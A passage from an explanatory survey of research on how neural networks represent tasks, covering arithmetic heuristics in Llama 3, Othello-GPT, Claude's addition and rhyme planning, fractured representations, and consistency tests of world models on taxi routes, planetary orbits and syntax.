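Nikankin and colleagues found quite different neurons in Llama 3. For each arithmetic operation, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to keep the circuit's faithfulness high. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a feature of one number, such as the first number being even, and often pass this information to later layers without directly raising the score of any answer.

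A single rule rarely determines the answer, but several together can. For example, if one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 165, then 158 is the only number that all three promote.

An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule, but it was fairly lenient, requiring only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those that the rule predicted. Removing neurons gave better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums. For individual sums, removing the neurons whose rules applied did far more harm than removing the same number whose rules didn't.

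Nikankin and colleagues also looked at the model's mistakes. Slightly more neurons applied when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, but their total support for the correct answer was a little weaker. Having too few rules therefore does not seem to explain the mistakes.

They tracked the rules over time in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. The rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic after 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the earliest stage at which it did arithmetic well. Later training added more rules of the same kind but, unlike training on modular addition, never replaced them with a general procedure.

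This may partly reflect how the models tokenize numbers. In Llama 3, every number up to 1,000 is a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that the methods people use depend on separate digits. A model with one token per digit might learn something closer to column addition. Nikankin and colleagues also searched for patterns that people can recognize, so they could have missed a procedure built from unfamiliar quantities.

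### Local rules in Othello-GPT

In 2024, a group of student researchers traced how Othello-GPT works out the state of its board, and *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, discusses their findings. One neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The neuron is sometimes wrong because it fires even when the disc on B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the board.

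The students found similar specialization in the choice of moves. Othello has 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a move to a particular square legal. Neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly, and each neuron was tied to a single square. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its square by an average of 1.5% and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is small, presumably because other neurons partly duplicate its function.

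The students concluded that the network had probably learned "a bag of heuristics", but they called their report interim and couldn't rule out that the network also contained a single compact algorithm.

Othello-GPT's heuristics may reflect its architecture more than its training objective. Working through the flips in order, as a person would, can take 60 steps, but the model's eight layers allow only about eight in sequence. It therefore has to compute much of the board in parallel, and one way to do this is to apply rules that are usually right and then correct their errors.

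### A sum and a rhyme in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers replace the model's layers of neurons with a substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret. They then trace how the features affect one another and the output. *Understanding LLMs* explains this method in plain terms.

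To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This method falls somewhere between the two kinds of circuit, because the estimate is a heuristic but the last-digit rule is exact and holds for all numbers with those endings.

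In another experiment, the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had apparently chosen the rhyme first and then written a line to fit it.

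However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after pretraining, so neither result shows what next-token prediction does on its own. The planning could come from pretraining, through the pre-caching that Rofin and colleagues describe, or from reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers.

### One skull, two networks

A network can also give the right output for every possible input without representing an obvious regularity in those outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activation as a picture to see how the network builds up the result.

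One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and the site randomly changed the networks that generated those pictures to create the next 15. The process had no target, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave a second network the same structure but random parameters, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's pixels, minimizing the squared error. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked identical.

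In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network handles the two halves of the skull separately, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one parameter of the bred network might widen the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with images of a butterfly and an apple.

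They call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled because things that should vary independently change together. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large language models.

We therefore can't tell from a perfect reconstruction whether a model represents the regularities in a picture. With the artificial languages, models with equal losses differed on prompts that never occur in the data. With pictures, the loss covers every pixel, so the networks behave differently only when someone alters them or trains them further. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree under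 intervention.

Large models never see every possible input, and Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to harm the models' answers where data are sparse. They report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have a single procedure for addition, or that its separate procedures may just cover more cases. Each test consisted of three attempts, so the results illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it.

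### Objections to the fracture hypothesis

The trained network might be orderly in some way that looking at single neurons doesn't reveal. Kumar and colleagues tested this by combining the neurons into the directions along which their activations vary most, which made the patterns only slightly more orderly. They also changed many parameters at once in random directions, and the trained network still produced meaningless distortions. These results are decent evidence against such hidden order, but research on modular multiplication is a reason for caution. Earlier analyses suggested that networks solve it using a dense mixture of frequencies with no clear method, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent disorder came from the way the networks were analyzed.

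Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of the same number. On a clock with 7 hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 4 are second and fourth in this list, and adding their positions gives the sixth number, 1, which is their product on this clock (2 × 4 = 8, one hour past 7). When the researchers ordered the numbers this way, they found that the network used a few clear frequencies, much like the network that adds.

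Another objection is that training on a single picture gives a network little reason to represent symmetry, because a network with enough neurons to draw the two halves separately isn't penalised for doing so. Training on many different skulls might favour a shared representation, and Kumar and colleagues propose testing this in future work. There is some evidence that scale helps. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which means less duplication. Kumar and colleagues reply that knowledge at the frontier will always appear in relatively few examples, however large the dataset.

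The comparison also isn't entirely fair to gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors chose which pictures to keep, and they probably preferred symmetrical ones and those with interesting offspring. The bred network may be better organized because these choices carried information about what matters in a picture, while the trained network received only pixel colours. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent may not be the main cause of the difference. They cite *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, in which Woolley and Stanley evolved networks towards fixed target pictures and got far more bloated networks than people had found without a target. If having a fixed target causes the problem, it applies directly to reconstruction, which always has one.

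*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder experiment with AI agents as the visitors. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* reports that a skull bred by the agents changed smoothly when the researchers altered its network, which was less fractured than one trained directly. But the agents may have learned human tastes from their training data, so this doesn't fully answer the objection.

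Two other studies tested whether a network's internal organization affects how it learns. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), small networks learned functions with the same values at $x$ and $-x$. Networks with an extra loss term that favoured equal activations for both inputs forgot less when they learned new functions. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) added a loss term meant to produce more orderly representations, which cut the number of steps before grokking by more than a factor of ten. Both results come from simple tasks, but they suggest that two networks with the same loss can differ in how well they learn afterwards.

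### Whether many rules can amount to a world model

A network made of heuristics can still represent the state and use it to make predictions, as Othello-GPT does with the board. Mitchell thinks a world model should also be abstract, so that it adapts to new situations, and easy to use for answering questions. She compares Othello-GPT's board to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which relied on many epicycles, and suggests that people form more abstract models because they can't store so many separate rules.

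A procedure is general when each of its parts does the same job for every input, however many parts it has. The modular-addition network adds up five partial scores, none of which reliably determines the answer by itself, and column addition relies on a memorized table of single-digit sums. Both methods are general in this sense, whereas the rule for A4 is useless for a move to A5.

The most direct test is to withhold cases from training. Nanda and colleagues withheld 70% of the pairs, and the network got nearly all of them right. For Othello, one could remove every game in which a move to A4 flips discs along its row, then test the network on those moves. A network with one flipping rule for all lines should get them right, but one with a separate rule for each line should fail. This test isn't possible with Llama 3 because nobody knows which of the half a million additions with results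 up to 1,000 appear in its training text.

Mitchell proposes testing adaptation with a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the additional squares, so it would need further training, and the test would have to measure how many fewer games it needs than a new network. The students suggest training networks of different sizes. Othello-GPT's 25 million parameters leave plenty of room for separate rules. If a network too small to store those rules could still predict legal moves, it would have to rely on something more general.

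## Testing whether a model's behaviour follows one consistent state

Researchers can also test for a world model using only the network's outputs. Two different Othello games can reach the same position, and a network whose predictions depend only on the position should then make the same predictions for both games as long as the same moves follow.

### Two tests of consistency

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They explain why the tests are needed with a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns and the only illegal move is to use a full column. Suppose each column holds three discs. The games "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same board, while "3, 3" leads to a different one. All seven columns are still open on both boards, so the legal next moves don't distinguish them.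 But playing column 3 twice is legal after "1, 2" and illegal after "3, 3", because the column has room for only one more disc.

The *compression test* takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction test* takes two sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and let $A(s)$ be the continuations that the model accepts after $s$. Then

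$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap(A(s_1)\setminus A(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

is the share of $B$ that the model accepts after $s_1$ and rejects after $s_2$. Precision works in the other direction. It is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really are legal from the first state only. Since a language model gives every token some probability, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets more than 1%.

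A model that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 ignores the board completely. With 1,000 rows instead of three, its predictions are still legal on more than 99% of boards. It passes the compression test because it treats all games alike, but its recall is zero.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training transformers from scratch on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text names a start and a destination and then lists the directions taken, such as N, E or SW. One transformer learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

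| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, because no network was perfect. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But it rarely accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, even though it had learned the city by the usual measures.

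The compression test is strict, however. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues drew 30 continuations after one route and failed the pair if the network rejected any of them after the other. A network that wrongly rejected 2.3% of continuations at random would pass only half the time, so the random-walk network's score of 0.50 could reflect fairly rare errors.

Low distinction scores are also harder to interpret for networks trained on shortest paths. Shortest paths never double back, so these networks can lower their loss by giving turns that do so almost no probability, even where they are legal. The test then counts a legal turn as one that the network rejects. A network could in principle have an accurate map and still get a low score because it was trained only on efficient routes.

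Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 trips between random pairs of points and followed each one on the real map. Wherever the network took a turn that didn't exist, their algorithm added a street in that direction, choosing the one that kept as much as possible of the remaining route valid. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing above others. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same overall rate. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the strange streets. But the sampled trips were unlike those in training, and the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the network.

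Vafa and colleagues also tested detours, replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones and letting it continue from there. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes for 74% of trips when the chance of a detour was 75%. That share was 51% when each detour was instead the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

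### An accurate map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and report in *World Modeling in Transformers* that it contains a good map after all. They computed a vector for each intersection from the network's average activations there, and could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new data. To test for streets, they inserted one intersection's vector, fed the network a turn, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection's vector grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. When they shifted the encoded position to a corner next to the destination, the network predicted the turn that would reach the destination from there.

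They attribute the illegal turns to the network sometimes confusing one intersection with another. It fits more than 4,500 vectors into a fairly small part of its activations, so the vectors overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another one can be stronger, and the network predicts a turn that is legal there. This happened mostly on long trips. The trips used to reconstruct the map covered a median of 32 moves, while training trips started 9 moves from their destination. Removing the interfering signals cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of error.

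In Beckmann and colleagues' experiments, the compression score apparently depended more on how hard the rest of the trip was than on whether two routes had led to the same internal state. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection and could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the two routes, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

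This convincingly answers the claim that the network's internal map looks like the reconstructed one, but the network's behaviour is still inconsistent. A driver with a perfect map who loses track of his position after an hour can't be relied on to handle a detour. This network had also already done best on both tests, so the result may not hold for networks trained on shortest paths.

### Random play and skilled play

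The training routes made a large difference even though the objective was the same. Results on Othello were similar. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. With a 10% chance of a random detour at each move, the first network still completed 97% of games legally and the second only 5%. The championship set was much smaller, which may again explain part of the difference.

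*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, 2025) found a similar contrast on grids. A GPT-2 model trained to predict random walks learned to represent its coordinates and, by the middle layers, no longer relied on the list of earlier directions. A model trained on shortest paths instead used a strategy tied to the particular path. Further training on random walks improved this second model's generalization but didn't change its strategy. A network's early training may therefore limit how much it gains from better data later.

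Training on random data doesn't guarantee consistency, either. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object that the 1% threshold in the two tests is arbitrary, and they propose a test that doesn't need one. They call a model *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence, and they search for counterexamples. In chess, an attacker plays White and always picks the legal move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. A network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97.2% of games against this attacker, in 67.3% when White played at random, and in 17.2% when White played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability.

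The network was much more reliable in games that resembled its own predictions than in games designed to make it fail. A single illegal move was enough to fail one of these adversarial games, so the network may still have played legally on the great majority of moves despite its 97.2% failure rate. But the failures show that it does not apply the rules of chess exactly.

Balogh and Jelasity also had White choose the moves that made a board probe least accurate. The network made illegal moves in 54.1% of these games, a smaller share than when White played at random. They conclude that the board state the probe recovers plays little causal role in the network's predictions. However, their probe reads the last layer, which only has to produce the next prediction, so the finding need not conflict with successful interventions on earlier layers in Othello and chess networks.

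### Fine-tuning as a test

The tests so far examine a finished network on the task it was trained for. But people mostly use pretrained models as a starting point for other tasks, and Vafa and colleagues designed their later *inductive bias probe* for that use. Despite the name, it involves no small model that reads activations. For Othello it works as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. All move sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
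2. Fine-tune the pretrained network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record its predicted labels for sequences that weren't in this set.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned networks.

No prediction on a new board is right or wrong, because its label is arbitrary. What matters is which sequences get the same predictions. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board, the two measures are

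$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\ne\phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if the network gives the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. D-IB is high if its labels for different boards agree no more often than coin flips would. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Because both measures compare only the network's labels, the probe doesn't depend on how the network encodes the board. This avoids the problem that black and white labels caused for earlier probes.

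Researchers compared a transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves with one that started the same fine-tuning from random parameters. They also trained both to answer ordinary questions about the board, such as whether it has more black discs than white.

| | Untrained transformer | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| More black discs than white? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
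| More black discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| More black discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining did not raise the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, so by this test it gave the transformer no preference for functions of the board. It raised R-IB for recurrent networks and Mamba, but lowered D-IB for all five architectures that Vafa and colleagues tried. Pretraining looks more helpful on the ordinary questions, where it cut the error on the question about black and white discs from 24.6% to 4.4%.

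Vafa and colleagues stress that architectures with better scores on the probe also tended to do better on these questions, but this doesn't explain why pretraining helped the transformer so much on one question and not at all on the other. The difference may come from the labels. The number of black discs changes gradually from board to board, and a network that encodes the board square by square can compute it easily. A random label can change completely when one disc flips. A network with an excellent representation of the board might therefore give similar boards similar labels and score worse on D-IB. The Othello test also used only openings of up to ten moves, where boards still have a lot in common.

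### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the pretrained networks tend to group states that allow the same next tokens, which is called next-token coarsening. They therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, so it was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same moves. The same pattern held for the other four architectures, and for all five on the task with an agent moving along a line.

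In another experiment, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Mamba often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. Its errors were mostly in discs that didn't affect the next move.

Two boards with the same legal moves probably share more discs than two boards with different legal moves, so similarity may explain part of the difference in D-IB. Similarity is a weaker explanation for the errors in the reconstructed boards. Rofin and colleagues found that predicting the next move gives a model no direct reason to encode irrelevant discs, which also makes coarsening plausible.

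A model can group states coarsely and still keep the finer distinctions between them. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that 91% of intersection vectors were closest to the average vector for intersections with the same legal turns, yet the individual intersections remained easy to tell apart. They argue that this arrangement is useful because, if the network confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it often recovers its position before the mistake matters.

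### Orbits without gravity

The best-known use of the inductive bias probe comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits takes the same step.

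A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of planets from ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, and positions were recorded at intervals of a week or six months, giving 20 billion tokens in total. On new solar systems, the model's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which nothing moves.

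For the probe, the researchers created 100 small datasets whose labels were simple linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

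Finally, they fine-tuned the network on forces from about 9,000 solar systems. They then ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on each of five samples of its predictions for other systems.

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
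| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law, and three don't even contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a formula search on poor predictions may well return a different odd formula each time. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the predictions were bad than that the network follows five laws.

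As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar labelled cases. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples. The control was given the masses, while the network had to infer them from the orbits, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. But missing information about mass can't fully explain the network's worse result. In the solar-system experiment, they had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion reveals much more about both, and the search returned $m_1/e^r$ instead of Newton's law.

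### Coordinates, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from three design choices. The first was to turn positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which ranged from −50 to 50 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. A transformer starts training with no information about which bins are next to each other, so it has to learn this from the data.

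It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the trained network's token vectors to the true coordinates and got an $R^2$ of 0.86. Plotted through this map, a circular orbit becomes four blurred clouds. A network that can't place positions accurately can't calculate distances well, and the force depends on distance. In smaller experiments with $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the quality of the map followed

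$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

so doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped a lot, but it also made the predicted positions less precise.

The bins are also coarse compared with the effects of gravity. From one week to the next, gravity changes Earth's weekly movement by about 0.0145 of its distance from the Sun, or about the width of one bin. For Jupiter, the change is less than a twentieth of a bin. Three successive tokens therefore contain very little information about the force, and a network has to combine many positions to predict well.

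The obvious alternative is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train on the squared error of the predicted position. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to error accumulation. During training, the network always receives correct past positions, but when it generates an orbit, it has to continue from its own slightly wrong ones. The errors grow until the planet crashes into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training:

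$$L=\sum_i\lVert r_{i+1}-f_\theta(r_i+\sigma\epsilon_i,\dots,r_0+\sigma\epsilon_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the position at step $i$, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The target stays exact, so the network learns to predict well from imperfect histories. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data tested.

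This still didn't produce Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, the network had apparently found Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse to the past and continuing along it. Linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the input to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 and the properties of the ellipse with only about 0.9.

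A small calculation shows why giving the network two positions favours learning the force. On a circular orbit of radius 1 in their units, with time steps of 0.2, a planet that moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) would reach (1.020, 0.199) if it repeated the same step. Its true next position is (0.980, 0.199). The difference of −0.040 in the first coordinate is the acceleration due to gravity, −1, times the square of the time step, 0.04. The straight-line part is easy to compute, so the network essentially only has to learn the force.

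### What the reply shows about the objective

Liu and colleagues mean something different by learning Newtonian mechanics than Vafa and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the network's activations encode the force while it predicts orbits. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on Newtonian quantities when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network could pass the first test and fail the second, as the Othello results suggest. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their networks on forces or change the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit changed with it, so their result doesn't show that the two-position network would pass the second test.

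Their problem was also easier, because every orbit in their data had the same star, fixed at the centre, with the same gravitational strength. The acceleration therefore depends only on the position, which the network receives as input, so a comparison with an untrained network would help to show how much of the 0.999 comes from training. In Vafa's data, the star's mass varies tenfold. A network given only two positions couldn't work out the mass, so it couldn't predict the next position accurately. It would need at least a third position to estimate the mass.

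The reply shows that learning by prediction does not always fail in the way the original experiment did. Bins, error accumulation and a long history all affected the outcome, and changing them required no knowledge of the inverse-square law. But the reply only partly defends next-token prediction. The networks that encoded the force precisely were no longer doing next-token prediction, since they output coordinates and were trained on squared error. More importantly, the networks with the long history, which encoded Kepler's ellipses, made more accurate forecasts. The force became prominent only after the researchers cut the history to two positions, which removed information that improved the predictions. They chose two because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more.

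It's also debatable whether an ellipse is the wrong thing to learn. For a single planet and a fixed star, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's future motion, so they describe the state as completely as position and velocity do. If something such as a passing star disturbed the planet, an ellipse fitted to the old path would be misleading, while a rule based on local forces could still predict the motion from the new position and velocity if it also included the new force. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian networks to have this kind of advantage but didn't test it.

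In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the binned coordinates and next-token prediction, and they report two additions that improved orbit forecasts. The first is a component that proposes each body's next movement from its position and motion relative to the other bodies. It learns from the next-token loss alone, but its design guarantees that rotating the whole system rotates the proposed movement in the same way. The second is training the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This required labels calculated from masses and velocities that don't appear among the input tokens. Christou and colleagues also warn that a better estimate of a physical quantity doesn't automatically lead to better long-range forecasts.

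## Training on the same data with different objectives

The taxi and orbit experiments found large differences between networks, but the networks usually differed in more than their objective. Some were trained on different routes, and others received their inputs in a different form. Training networks on the same examples and changing only the objective shows more clearly what the objective contributes. If the networks then give the same outputs on familiar cases but different outputs on withheld ones, the data can't explain the difference.

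Researchers can change which tokens the loss covers or what input the network receives when it predicts each token. Some of these changes also require a different architecture, so some comparisons isolate the effect of the objective less well than others.

### Two rules for forming a question

English speakers turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question. The first moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. The second moves the main verb's auxiliary, which requires knowing how the words group into phrases. The rules produce different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The first gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", while the second gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

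In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on five tasks, using examples that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences that fit only the structural one.

| Task | Word-order rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main verb's auxiliary |
| German questions | Move the first auxiliary or modal verb | Move the one that belongs to the main verb |
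| Active to passive | Move the second noun to the front | Move the object to the front |
| Past to present tense | Match each verb to the nearest noun before it | Match each verb to its subject |
| Simple agreement ("my zebra by the yaks" + "swims" or "swim") | Match the verb to the nearest noun before it | Match the verb to its subject |

For every task except simple agreement, the network had to copy a sentence instead of transforming it in half of the 100,000 training examples. The copied sentences included types like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, so the training data contained such sentences but never the questions formed from them.

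The researchers compared five objectives. Language modelling, their name for next-token prediction, trains the model to predict every token in the text. In the example about the dogs, the statement and the marker that requests a question together have 11 tokens and the question has 10, so the loss has 21 terms.

*Prefix language modelling* keeps only the last ten terms, which cover the question. *Sequence-to-sequence* training keeps the same ten terms but uses one network to read the statement and another to write the question. In *classification*, the network outputs only the auxiliary that begins the question. In *cloze completion*, it fills in a blank at each place in the question where an auxiliary could appear.

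Almost all the networks got close to 100% on new sentences that fit both rules. On the sentences that separate the rules, only language modelling did well on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% over five runs on English questions and on tense, where a network that followed the word-order rule would score 0%. On each task, at least one of its runs reached 100%. Ahuja and colleagues also varied the size and depth of the networks trained with the other objectives. The best of these on English questions, a 12-layer prefix language model, averaged 60%. With suitable settings, prefix language models matched ordinary ones on German questions and passives.

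Sequence-to-sequence training did almost as well as language modelling on tense, but a network can also get those test sentences right by matching the main verb to the first noun. Probes suggest that the sequence-to-sequence network did something like this. They recovered categories such as "singular noun" with 99% accuracy from the language model's final layer, but with only about 50% accuracy from the sequence-to-sequence network's.

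The most informative comparison is between ordinary and prefix language modelling, because the two can use the same architecture and data and differ only in whether the loss covers the statement. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network that must predict whole sentences faces many dependencies between words, and that one phrase structure accounts for them more simply than a separate word-order rule for each. The copying examples fit this explanation, because a network scored only on the copy can reproduce the sentence about the walrus without any grammar, while knowing some grammar makes the original much easier to predict. When the researchers removed the copying examples, the language model's accuracy on English questions dropped considerably. The objective therefore helped only when the data contained the right kinds of sentence.

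To test the idea about simplicity, the researchers wrote a structural grammar and a word-order grammar for the agreement task and scored each by

$$P(\text{grammar}\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{grammar})\,P(\text{data}\mid\text{grammar})$$

where simpler grammars have a higher $P(\text{grammar})$. With 120 types of sentence in the data, the structural grammar scored better, and the transformer chose the right form of the main verb almost every time. With only 12 types, a cruder grammar beat both, and the transformer was right about half the time. This is only a correlation across two datasets, but it agrees with the preference for short programs that Mészáros and colleagues proposed.

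A network that mostly follows the structural rule may still retain the word-order rule. Partway through training on English questions, one language model scored 30% on the test sentences. Removing some of its attention heads raised the score to 100%, while removing a different selection lowered it to 0% without affecting performance on familiar sentences. The researchers could still find both kinds of subnetwork for most of the rest of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed word order. With ambiguous data, the objective seems to change how much the network relies on each of two rules it has learned.

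### Finding a path through a star

Next-token prediction does much worse on a puzzle in Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several paths lead outwards from a central node, and the network has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 3, and there are two paths:

$$4\to9\to2\to7\qquad\qquad4\to1\to8\to3$$

The prompt lists the six connections in random order, along with the start and the goal. The correct answer is 4, 1, 8, 3. A person would probably work backwards from the goal, since only one connection leads to each node.

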